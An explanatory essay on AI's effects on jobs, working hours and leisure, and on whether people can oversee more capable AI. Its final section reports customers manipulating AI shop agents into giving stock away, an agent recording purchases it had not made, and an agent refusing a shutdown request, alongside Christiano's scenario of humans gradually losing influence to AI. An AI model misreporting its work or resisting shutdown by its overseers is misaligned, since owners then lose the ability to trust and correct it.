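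Job losses in the model depend on how quickly pay adjusts as well as on what AI can do, so a forecast of mass unemployment and a forecast of collapsing pay may assume the same AI. The main version assumes that cognitive workers' pay moves halfway each year toward the level at which firms would employ them all. In the extreme scenario, this leaves 17.9% of them unemployed. If pay adjusted immediately, only 2.6% would be unemployed, but cognitive workers' pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay moved a tenth of the way each year, it would hardly fall, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

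In this model, people who lose their jobs and can't find work stay in the labour force as unemployed, whereas the economists in the survey expect many of them to stop looking. The two forecasts are therefore easier to compare by counting only people with jobs. In the extreme scenario, about 8% fewer people have jobs in 2030 than would have without AI. That is about the same as the difference between the survey's rapid and slow scenarios in 2050, twenty years later. The forecasts differ much more about output, which by 2030 grows by 15.4% a year in the extreme scenario and by about 3.3% in the survey.

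Even the extreme scenario falls well short of an economy with superintelligence. In it, AI is involved in 30% of all work, and the model leaves out robots that could take over physical jobs. Research can't cause explosive growth, because physical tasks hold it back and new ideas don't improve the AI. Any gains from AI that improves itself must be part of the starting assumptions. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because robotics would matter more after that. The extreme scenario could also be too mild because the model ignores further job losses that could follow if unemployed people spend less.

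Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The typical respondent expects AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. On the hardest task, making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, 39% expect AI to succeed by 2030 and 40% say it never will.

When the researchers put the survey answers into their model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with cognitive employment down 4.2% and unemployment at 4.6%. Nobody in the survey forecast unemployment, so this isn't quite a public forecast of it. Only 3,259 people answered every question the model needed, and the researchers took the model's remaining assumptions from the substantial scenario, which would tend to pull the results toward it.

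### Specialists and coordinators

*Organizing Intelligence*, by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, separates human-level AI from superintelligence, which neither set of scenarios does. It models how firms would combine people and AI in each case. Every worker in the model has a level of competence at particular tasks and a separate level of coordination, the ability to work well with others.

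In the main example there are six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and the writers score the reverse. The coordinators score only 1 for each, but they make teams work better. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills,

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2},$$

where $\bar{y}_1$ is the average for coding and $\bar{y}_2$ the average for writing. A team of coders scores only 1.8, because its poor writing holds it back. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill and scores 5. This is why a team of people can do better than copies of an AI that is more competent than any one of them working alone.

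Coordination determines how large a firm should be. If the average level in the firm is $c$, the most productive size is

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1.$$

Coders and writers have a level $c$ of 0.75, so their best firm has six people. In a larger firm, each person loses too much time to meetings and misunderstandings. Adding a coordinator with a level of 0.97 makes a firm of seven worthwhile. As $c$ approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, and above 1 a bigger firm always produces more per worker.

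The paper's minimal AGI has the same competence and coordination as the average person working alone. Superintelligence exceeds everyone in both, with coordination above 1. The example has a large market that can absorb any amount of output and a small one that can't.

| | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | All work, for pay of 4.15 | All work, for 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | All work, for 2.90 | All work, for 1.30 |
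| AI better at every task, but no better at coordination | Work in the small market, for 0.39 | Work with AI in the large market, for 0.48 |
| Threshold of superintelligence | Work in the small market | Unemployed |

Minimal AGI lowers pay by about 30% for coders and writers and 46% for coordinators, but nobody loses a job. As AI becomes more skilled, coordinators come to earn more than coders and writers, because coordinating a team of very competent machines is worth more than writing code alongside them. At the threshold of superintelligence, AI organises itself better than any person could, so firms no longer need coordinators, while coders and writers keep their jobs. An accounting firm's manager could therefore have a safer job than its bookkeepers for years, but still lose it before they lose theirs.

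The specialists keep their jobs because they can undercut the AI on price, even though it is better than they are, as in Smith's argument about comparative advantage. Running one copy of the AI costs 1, whereas the example assumes that people will work for anything above 0.25. The result applies only at the threshold, and the paper doesn't consider what happens to the specialists if the AI keeps improving.

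How far employment falls also depends on the lowest wage people will accept. In another version of the model, nobody works for less than 1, which is also what the AI costs. Imas, Koh and Legg give the AI a score of 4 for both skills and gradually improve its coordination. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. Firms made up only of AI then become cheaper than firms made up only of people, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. This AI is less than half as good as the best people at each task and still below the coordination threshold, so in this version mass job loss can happen before superintelligence. When AI replaces people within mixed firms, employment falls gradually.

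The numbers illustrate a mechanism and can't be used to predict when changes will happen. The example assumes that people never learn new skills, and the authors admit that their formula for the effect of firm size is somewhat ad hoc. The evidence they cite suggests that current AI is well below the coordination threshold. Ord estimates that doubling the number of agents in a team raises its output by only about 40% to 60%, although this leaves out the value of finishing sooner.

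### Employment so far

AI has so far had little effect on total employment. *Organizing Intelligence* summarises studies which find that chatbots have barely changed average earnings or hours, and that only 3% to 7% of the time they save translates into higher pay. Karger and colleagues cite another study, which finds that the mix of US occupations has stayed broadly stable. But much of this research covers the period before firms began to use AI agents, so it may understate AI's current effects.

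Young workers are doing worse. In the occupations most exposed to AI, estimates of the fall in junior employment range from 7.7% to 19%, and starting wages have dropped by 4.2%. Senior workers' jobs and pay have held steady or improved. Firms have mostly reduced junior employment by hiring fewer people, which fits the Federal Reserve estimate of slower growth in software jobs and helps explain why employers cite AI in so few layoffs.

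It is less clear whether AI caused this. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other jobs after generative AI spread. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it had little to do with which firms had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, the firms that use it should have cut junior jobs the most. A general slowdown in hiring could explain some of the decline, although AI could also reduce junior jobs at firms that don't use it if they lose business to firms that do.

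The clearest losses are on freelancing websites, where the number of jobs and workers' earnings fell after generative AI arrived, and the remaining jobs became more complex. *Organizing Intelligence* predicts this pattern, since a freelancer who works alone lacks the protection of a well-organised team.

### Telling a small effect from an early one

Korinek and colleagues point out that weak effects so far could mean AI will never change employment much, or that a very large change has only just begun. Their three scenarios show why it is so hard to tell which. All start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI can help with 14% of the economy's tasks and people use it for a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. Even if AI made this work 40% more productive, productivity across the whole economy would rise by only about 0.3%, which normal fluctuations would easily hide.

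Their formulas also show how long the scenarios stay close together.

| Share of all work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

In early 2027, the modest and extreme scenarios are only one percentage point apart, which is probably too little to detect because the starting figure itself comes from surveys of firms and records of how people use Claude. By early 2028, the extreme figure is more than three times the modest one, and the difference should be detectable in good surveys.

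Heavy use of AI alone wouldn't show that it is replacing workers, because it could be helping them instead. Layoffs are a late signal, and hiring in exposed occupations would fall before them. In the model's normal conditions, about 0.6% of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month, so employers could cut these jobs by about 7% in a year without dismissing anyone. The next signal to watch, after hiring, is how long displaced office workers take to find a different kind of job. A normal search takes about three months, but the typical respondent in the public survey expects it to take eight months for someone displaced by AI in 2030.

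Relative pay would be another sign, because in the extreme scenario electricians and care workers earn far more than they would have without AI while office pay falls behind. So far, wages in the sectors most exposed to AI haven't fallen, according to research cited by Karger and colleagues. But a small pay gap wouldn't rule out large job losses, because employment falls further when pay is slow to adjust.

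If *Organizing Intelligence* is right that firms can switch to AI suddenly, employment figures would give little warning, since everyone might still have a job shortly before the switch. The paper therefore proposes measuring how much more a team of AI agents produces when a firm adds agents, how firms divide their spending between payroll and AI, and how many firms run almost entirely on AI. AI-native startups already employ about 25% fewer people than similar young companies. If they began to take customers from established firms in one industry after another, total employment could fall quickly without any employer replacing its staff.

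## Whether people gain leisure or only lose work

When machines take over work, people may gain free time or lose their jobs. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought this would pass, and predicted that within a hundred years a 15-hour week would be enough. He expected people to work even that much mainly because they would be unhappy with nothing to do.

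### Keynes's forecast and the record

Keynes expected living standards in the leading countries to rise four- to eightfold in a century if there were no major wars or large population increase. He accepted that people might never have enough of the things they want in order to feel superior to others. But he thought they would satisfy their other needs, perhaps quite soon, and then prefer to put their energy into something other than earning.

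In *The 15-Hour Week* (2021), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts compared these forecasts with the record for British men, because Keynes seems to have had only men's jobs in mind.

| | 1931 | Keynes's forecast for 2030 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (1931 = 100) | 100 | 400–800 | 515 |
| Men's paid hours per year | 2,500 | 780 | 1,840 |
| Lifetime hours outside paid work and sleep, for a man aged 20 | 169,000 | 259,000 (Crafts's reconstruction) | 268,000 |

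Keynes was right about income, despite a world war, but far too optimistic about the working week. He looks more accurate in the last row. A man of 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. Keynes made no forecast for a whole lifetime, so Crafts built one from a 15-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s predicted. By that measure, men have gained slightly more time away from paid work than Keynes would have expected. However, they now spend more of it on housework, so leisure alone rose by about 42%, compared with 57% in the reconstructed forecast.

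This is a useful correction, but about three quarters of the extra retirement comes from men living longer, which isn't what Keynes meant by solving the economic problem. People also have to save for a longer retirement, which helps explain why the working week stayed long.

Other countries show a similar pattern. Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020) reports that annual hours per worker have fallen by nearly 60% in Germany since the late nineteenth century. In the United States they have fallen by 43% since 1870, but only a little since about 1950, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *The Decline of Working Hours, in the Long Run and Recently* (2023). The typical American worked ten hours a day, six days a week in the 1880s, and eight hours a day, five days a week by 1940. The long-run figures combine data on full-time production workers outside farming, up to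 1938, with data on everyone with a job, from 1950 (Our World in Data, *Annual working hours per worker*, 2025). This may exaggerate the fall somewhat, but the fall is far too large to be explained by the change in who is counted.

### Why higher pay can lengthen or shorten hours

Suppose a nurse works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, and then hourly pay doubles. The nurse can now earn the same $800 in 20 hours, and so can afford to work less. But each hour off now costs $40 in lost pay instead of $20, which is a reason to work more. Economists call these the income effect and the substitution effect. A nurse who mainly wants to cover the bills will cut back, while one who used to turn down a Saturday shift at $20 an hour may accept it at $40.

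Historically, the income effect has been slightly stronger. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours in developed countries have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year for more than a century. In their model, when productivity and hourly pay rise by a factor of $g$, hours change by a factor of

$$g^{-\nu}.$$

If productivity grows by 2% a year and hours fall by 0.4%, ν is about 0.2. The nurse would then choose to work about 35 hours and take most of the gain as income. The table applies the same formula to larger increases in pay.

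| Hourly pay | Weekly hours | Weekly income |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 40 | 1 |
| 2 times as high | 35 | 1.7 |
| 13 times as high | 24 | 7.8 |
| 135 times as high | 15 | 51 |

With pay growing by 2% a year, a three-day week would be about 130 years away and Keynes's 15-hour week about 250. If AI raised pay by 10% a year, the three-day week would be about 27 years away. The formula fits the British record fairly well. It implies that a fivefold rise in income should have cut hours by about a third, and they fell by 26%.

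The formula fits the United States since 1950 less well, because hours per person of working age have hardly changed. Boppart and Krusell explain that many more people took paid jobs while hours per worker kept falling slowly. A bigger problem for AI forecasts is that the formula assumes pay rises with productivity, which may stop being true if machines replace workers.

### Forty per cent unemployment or a three-day week

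The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that people worry too much about the number of hours AI will take over and too little about how the remaining hours are shared. His Marginal Revolution blog post *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026) notes that a 40% unemployment rate sounds catastrophic and a three-day week sounds wonderful, yet "to a first approximation these are the same thing", because total hours worked fall to 60% of their previous level in both cases. The headline of Lichtenberg's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026) omits that qualification and calls them the same thing.

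An accounting firm with thirty employees, each working 40 hours a week at $25 an hour, has a weekly wage bill of $30,000. If software takes over 40% of the hours, the firm can dismiss twelve people and keep paying the other eighteen $1,000 a week, or it can keep all thirty for three days a week at $600 each. Either way, its wage bill falls to $18,000. Paying all thirty $1,000 for three days' work would add $12,000, the full amount the software saved.

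The staff therefore get a three-day week without a pay cut only if they receive the whole saving. The owner may want to keep it as profit, and competition may force the firm to pass it on to clients as lower fees. A firm that gave it all to the staff could lose business to one that didn't, unless the same rules applied to both.

Firms can also use the saved time to produce more. Michael Manos, chief technology officer at the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Lichtenberg that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, and that the company could now get 20 hours' worth of work done. Long hours don't always reflect how much work there is to do. In a 2018 survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries, described in a Fortune commentary (2026), 45% thought they could easily finish their work in five hours a day without interruptions.

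Sharing work also requires that people can do one another's jobs. If the work that remains is signing audits, a bookkeeper can't take over two days of an auditor's week. And because each employee costs money to train and insure, employers have a reason to prefer eighteen full-time staff to thirty part-time ones.

Tabarrok's best evidence is that the United States has already absorbed a cut of this size. Annual working hours fell from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 today without a matching rise in unemployment, and the share of their lives that people spend working fell from about 30% to 10%. So a large fall in hours needn't leave people idle and poor. But the fall took 150 years, while wages rose and governments passed laws limiting hours. A comparable change within a decade would leave much less time for people to retrain and governments to legislate. Tabarrok expects a slower transition,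 and suggests an AI dividend and more public holidays.

### Who could afford to work less

If AI remains a tool, most people still earn wages and choose their hours from what employers offer. Working hours may fall only modestly. With ν at 0.2, twenty years of 2% pay growth would shorten a 40-hour week to 37 hours, and 3% growth would shorten it to about 35.5. If a few human tasks become very scarce, the gains would be uneven. Someone whose pay quadrupled might choose a 30-hour week, while a person who couldn't learn those tasks would have free time but no wage.

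Under full automation, people's leisure depends on their assets or transfers. If wages stay flat while the economy grows, as in Restrepo's basic model, an accountant with no other income could afford no more time off than today, while a neighbour with shares could stop working. Some people could therefore still work full time because wages are their only income, even in an economy rich enough for everyone to retire.

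Superintelligence could fund a public dividend large enough for anyone to live on. But the recipients would depend on whoever controlled the systems, and would have no work to withhold if they disliked the terms.

### Evidence on life without paid work

Lottery prizes give people money to live on without raising the wage they give up when they take time off, and chance picks the winners. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) followed US winners through administrative records. For each extra dollar of unearned income, households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings and spent 60 cents more. If the same average held for a public dividend, a household receiving $20,000 a year would earn about $10,000 less.

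Swedish lottery winners responded less. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found that winners' earnings fell modestly, immediately and lastingly. Using a model fitted to their data, they estimate that a dollar of unearned income reduces lifetime earnings by 17 cents for a winner aged 20 and 4 cents for one aged 60. The two studies measure the response differently, so the gap between them may partly reflect method. Both suggest that people with extra money give up some of their work but not all of it. But these winners lived among people who still had jobs, and staying at home might be much more attractive if few of their friends went to work.

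Basic-income trials use smaller, regular payments. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports on a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The first group worked one to two hours less a week, and leisure increased more than any other use of their time. Their mental health improved at first, but this effect had faded by the second year. The trial is good evidence about a modest supplement to wages but much weaker evidence about a permanent income for people who can't find work, because the participants knew that the payments would end and they would need a job.

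Unemployment looks far worse. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Residents had much more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though borrowing had become free. But they were also poor and had lost their jobs suddenly, with no prospect of new ones, so the study can't show how much of their apathy came from lacking work rather than money.

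*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, describes an experiment in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh that separated the effect of work from the effect of income. It randomly divided 745 people into a group with paid work, a group that received the same money without working, and a comparison group. Work improved wellbeing substantially more than money alone, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is strong evidence that a job can provide more than income. But camp residents had few other ways to fill a day, so work may matter less to people with clubs, classes and the chance to travel.

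Retired people are the largest group who live without paid work, and many do well. Crafts cites British surveys in which average life satisfaction was 7.8 out of 10 at age 65 and 7.85 at 70, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. Older people differ from younger ones in other ways, so stopping work may not be the cause. But retirees are closer to the hopeful version of an automated society than the unemployed in Marienthal were, because they have an income, they expected to stop working and nobody looks down on them for it. They have also usually had a career, which a 25-year-old who never gets a job would not have.

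### Purpose when nobody needs to work

Keynes dreaded the age of leisure. He saw the idle rich as the first people to reach it, and thought most of them had failed disastrously at living without work. He hoped that others would do better with practice and, in the meantime, share the remaining work as widely as possible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. Losing paid work is the easier part, since people could turn to hobbies, friends and children, but machines might make effort pointless there too. Someone who exercises to stay fit would have less reason to if a drug had the same effect. Bostrom still thinks such a life could be extremely good, full of pleasure and rich experience, with purposes that people set for themselves in games or inherit through traditions. It is hard to judge from today's evidence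 whether a chosen purpose can feel as serious as a necessary one, because even retired people still have necessary things to do, such as looking after grandchildren or helping neighbours.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs ask how a planner who wanted the greatest total wellbeing would divide work and income as the value of labour fell. The planner would let people leave work in stages, starting with those who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. Many welfare systems do the opposite and push people with low earning power into work. People who like their jobs for the company or the routine could keep them. Korinek and Juelfs see a case for encouraging work if it also supports friendships or political stability, but in the long run they would rather provide these in other ways.

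Their answer differs from Tabarrok's three-day week because some people would stop working entirely while others carried on. This might well produce more enjoyment from the same number of hours. But the people still working would have to accept supporting those who don't, which could be harder to sustain politically than a shorter week for everyone.

### Proposals for a shorter week

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill to cut the standard US working week from 40 hours to 32, and both cited AI as a reason. According to Truthout's *Bernie Sanders Reintroduces Bill to Make 32-Hour Workweek New Federal Standard*, the limit would fall by two hours a year for four years. Employers would have to pay time and a half for hours above the limit, and couldn't cut weekly pay to make up for the shorter week.

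Cutting the work week from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay raises hourly pay by 25%. The employer's labour cost per unit stays the same if AI also raises output per hour by 25%, but goes up by about 14% if AI raises it by only 10%. In Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders' 32-hour workweek plan could make life 'more unaffordable'*, David McIntosh of the conservative group Club for Growth argues that workers could lose jobs and benefits under the plan. His concern is reasonable for firms where AI has changed little, such as a care home that would have to hire more staff to cover the same shifts.

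The bill would also give people more leisure than they have tended to choose. Boppart and Krusell estimate that workers whose hourly pay rose by 25% would cut a 40-hour week to about 38 hours. But if people work long hours partly to keep up with their neighbours, as Keynes's point about superiority implies, they might all prefer a law that lets everyone stop earlier, even if they would not cut their hours that much on their own.

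In a policy paper quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*, OpenAI instead proposes that governments encourage trials of a 32-hour week with pay, output and service levels held constant. Firms whose trials succeed would then make the shorter week permanent or let staff save up the time as paid leave.

Earlier trials of shorter working hours went well. In 2022, 61 British companies moved to a four-day week without cutting pay. James (2026) reports in *When 61 UK companies cut the working week to four days* that revenue stayed roughly flat, burnout fell for 71% of staff and 56 firms continued with the arrangement. Between 2015 and 2019, Iceland cut hours but not pay for more than 2,500 people, and their wellbeing improved, according to Financial Express' *Why are we still working so much?*. These results show that some employers can shorten the week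 even without advanced AI. But the British firms had volunteered, so they were probably the ones most likely to succeed, and the trial had no randomly chosen comparison group.

The US bill described in *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2026) would limit hours for "nonexempt" employees, those with a legal right to overtime. That leaves out many salaried managers and professionals, although much of their work is the kind AI does best. A limit on hours also can only share out work that employers still want people to do. A paralegal whose whole job is done by software would need a new job or a dividend, however short the standard week became.

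## Whether people can direct systems more capable than themselves

A shorter working week or a public dividend lasts only as long as people can enforce the rules on AI systems and the firms that run them. If AI becomes much more capable than they are, its owners and regulators will have to direct systems whose work they can't do themselves and may not fully understand.

People already have some control over experts who know more than they do. Patients choose their surgeons, shareholders appoint managers, and voters elect governments whose officials understand sewage treatment and interest rates. Optimists think people could control more capable AI systems in much the same way.

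### Bosses who know less than their staff

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, LeCun compares scientists' future relationship with AI to a PhD adviser's relationship with a student. The adviser suggests a problem, and the student comes back with something interesting. LeCun expects people to remain the boss even of AI systems that are better researchers than they are, because people use these systems for their own purposes. In earlier remarks reported by Entrepreneur, he applied this view to superintelligence too.

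LeCun is right that a boss doesn't have to be the best at the job. He describes a good research manager as someone who hires the best people, points them in a good direction and gets out of the way. But this works because the manager can eventually tell whether the research was any good, and because researchers want salaries and recognition that the manager can withhold. Intelligence may not bring a desire to dominate, as LeCun has long argued, but an AI could end up making the decisions without wanting to, because people stopped checking them.

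The economist Robin Hanson is also hopeful, for reasons from principal-agent theory. This branch of economics studies what happens when one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) who knows or does things the principal can't see. For example, a mechanic can charge for replacing a part that wasn't worn. Economists call the extra income an agent gets this way an agency rent.

Hanson was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which machines become very good at meeting measurable targets, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police, while people gradually lose influence over society's direction. Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* argues that this would leave people worse off only if agency rents and failures grew much faster than the value that AI produced. Research on human agents doesn't find that smarter agents cause more trouble.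 Most of its models assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. Agency problems are worse when agents can hide what they do, are hard to replace or can coordinate with one another, or when results are noisy. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do better with a less capable minister.

Real child monarchs had mixed experiences with the adults who governed for them. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and Cardinal Mazarin largely ran the government until Louis was 22. Mazarin collected an enormous private fortune, an agency rent, but left the monarchy stronger. Edward V of England inherited the throne at twelve in 1483. Within three months his uncle and protector, Richard, took the crown, and Edward disappeared.

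Richard didn't need to be cleverer than Mazarin, which supports Hanson's point that intelligence isn't the main problem. But standard principal-agent models leave out what Richard did, because they assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Very few of them include a principal who is less capable than the agent. The modest rents they predict are therefore weak evidence about an AI that could ignore a court or do something nobody had thought of. Louis also grew up and took over the government himself, whereas people wouldn't catch up with AI by waiting.

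Christiano has replied that even modest rents can add up. An adviser who takes 2% of a fortune each year, and invests it at the same return, will own half of the total after about 34 years. The original owner may be richer than ever by then but has only half the influence. AI could accumulate wealth this way only if it could keep what it gained, which depends partly on property law.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) finds that the usual ways of keeping agents honest (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may work badly on AI. A fund manager who steals can lose their salary, licence, reputation and freedom. An AI has none of these to lose, although the company that built it does. Human specialists also have peers of similar ability who can check their work. A surgeon can spot a colleague's mistake, but a second copy of an AI may well miss a mistake made by the first.

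Owners of AI have some advantages that employers lack. They can test an AI manager on a thousand past decisions before appointing it, read every message it sends and replace it in an afternoon. By Hanson's criteria, an agent that is easy to observe and replace should be cheap. AI managers might therefore serve their owners better than human managers do, provided the owners can tell good work from bad.

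### Cheap work and expensive checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that it may become hard to tell whether AI has done its work well. They say computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of doing work with AI, while the cost of checking it falls more slowly because checking depends on human time and experience. In their view, chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can judge the results in seconds.

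An accountant who needs two hours to check a set of accounts can check 20 sets in a 40-hour week. If AI prepares 2,000 sets in that week, the accountant can check 1% of them, and the firm has to decide what to do with the rest.

Catalini, Hui and Wu divide work into four regimes according to how cheaply AI can do it and whether people can afford to check it. An accounting firm might have work in all four.

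| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: matching a client's invoices to its bank payments | Runaway risk zone: writing a twenty-year tax plan for a family company |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing the office roof, which either leaks or doesn't | Pure tacit zone: judging whether a client's founder is ready to hand over the business |

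Directing a more capable AI is dangerous when people can't judge its work until much later. For example, AI can write a professional-looking twenty-year tax plan in minutes, but nobody finds out whether the plan was any good until long after the client has paid.

Catalini, Hui and Wu think people will have a lasting role because machines' work needs checking. They argue, against Restrepo, that people will be missed, because unchecked output can look valuable when it isn't. People would decide what they want, machines would do the work, and people would then check it and accept liability for it.

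But if checking is expensive, firms have a reason to skip it. Suppose a firm earns $100 for each AI-written tax plan, and one plan in a hundred contains an error that does $20,000 of damage. Checking a plan costs $80 and catches any error. If the firm has to pay for only $5,000 of the damage, it makes an average of $50 on each unchecked plan and $20 on each checked one. It will skip the check, even though unchecked plans do an average of $200 of damage each. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would lose an average of $100 on each unchecked plan and would start checking.

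Catalini, Hui and Wu expect unchecked work to spread for this reason unless governments make firms liable for the damage. There may also be fewer people who can check the work well. Junior accountants learn to recognise mistakes by doing the routine work that AI is taking over, and senior accountants provide the examples that train AI to replace them. If an AI and the AI checking it have the same blind spots, the check creates false confidence.

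Human checking can be more effective than the 1% figure suggests, because auditors can check a sample instead of every file. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen files and finds no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its files contain errors, whether it has ten thousand files or ten million. Sampling works when errors are fairly common and a person can recognise them. It is much less useful for rare disasters, or for a tax plan whose faults take twenty years to appear.

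The argument therefore supports a human role where mistakes are expensive, someone has to pay for them and people can find them. It doesn't imply many jobs, since one person can check a huge amount of work by sampling it.

### Shops with an AI manager

A few small businesses already have AI managers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. Anthropic worked on the project with Andon Labs, which tests AI for safety. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. According to The Decoder, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their cost.

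A second phase used newer models, better business software and extra machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but it still sees a wide gap between a capable AI and a completely robust one. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Seymour approved customers' requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Seymour and Claudius were both versions of Claude, so this is a small example of the false confidence that Catalini, Hui and Wu warn about.

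Customers also tried to cheat the machines. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes that *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated a similar machine into giving away its entire stock.

Andon Labs followed this with a harder test in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. It gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna interviewed and hired the staff, and it chooses the stock, sets prices, plans shifts and handles the banking. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening, Luna reported growing revenue but predicted that novelty would bring people in only once.

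Sales have been poor, and the shop is clearly unprofitable. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and spent about $20,000 on AI. Rent is $7,500 a month, so rent and AI together cost about $57,500 over that period, nearly three times the shop's revenue, before wages or stock. The size of the total loss is less certain. *KI-Agentin Luna* reports that a little over $60,000 of the budget remained after five months, while Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the shop was down $62,000 after four, so one of the reports may have confused the money lost with the money left.

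AI management may not be the only reason for the shop's losses. Revenue of $4,000 a month wouldn't cover the rent under any manager, and Andon Labs has no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. But some of Luna's decisions were plainly bad, such as charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

Luna is a kind and forgetful boss. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel and offered another an advance from a payment account it didn't have. One employee told the *New York Times*, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Andon Labs has had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

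In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Before Luna made its recommendation, Andon Labs asked it to look up its policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Luna makes most of the daily decisions, but Andon Labs owns the business, legally employs the staff and can overrule Luna.

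Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an enthusiastic account of the café's first weeks, and the café has passed a labour inspection. However, Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

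Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks AI could already run a vending business, and expects it to be able to run a company like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists gave orders to another Andon agent. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter of authorisation, but it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. If any customer can make that request, refusing it is sensible, and would be alarming only if the owner couldn't shut the agent down either.

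These businesses show that an AI can hold a manager's job while people keep final authority, but they are an easy test of human control because Luna's mistakes are obvious to a shop assistant. Owners would find it harder to supervise a manager whose decisions were usually better than theirs, because they couldn't easily pick out the bad ones. Kindness also may not last in a competitive market, since Petersson says more ruthless models made more money in Andon's tests.

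### Chief executives on paper

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks Narayanan about a world in which people are "CEOs on paper" who have to let AI make all the decisions because every competing company does the same. Narayanan replies, "I think we're definitely headed for that world," but isn't sure this is a safety risk, comparing it to the internet, which no company could now compete without. Narayanan expects the change to take decades. In Narayanan's view, as AI takes over some of a chief executive's tasks, the job would shift toward whatever AI still can't do.

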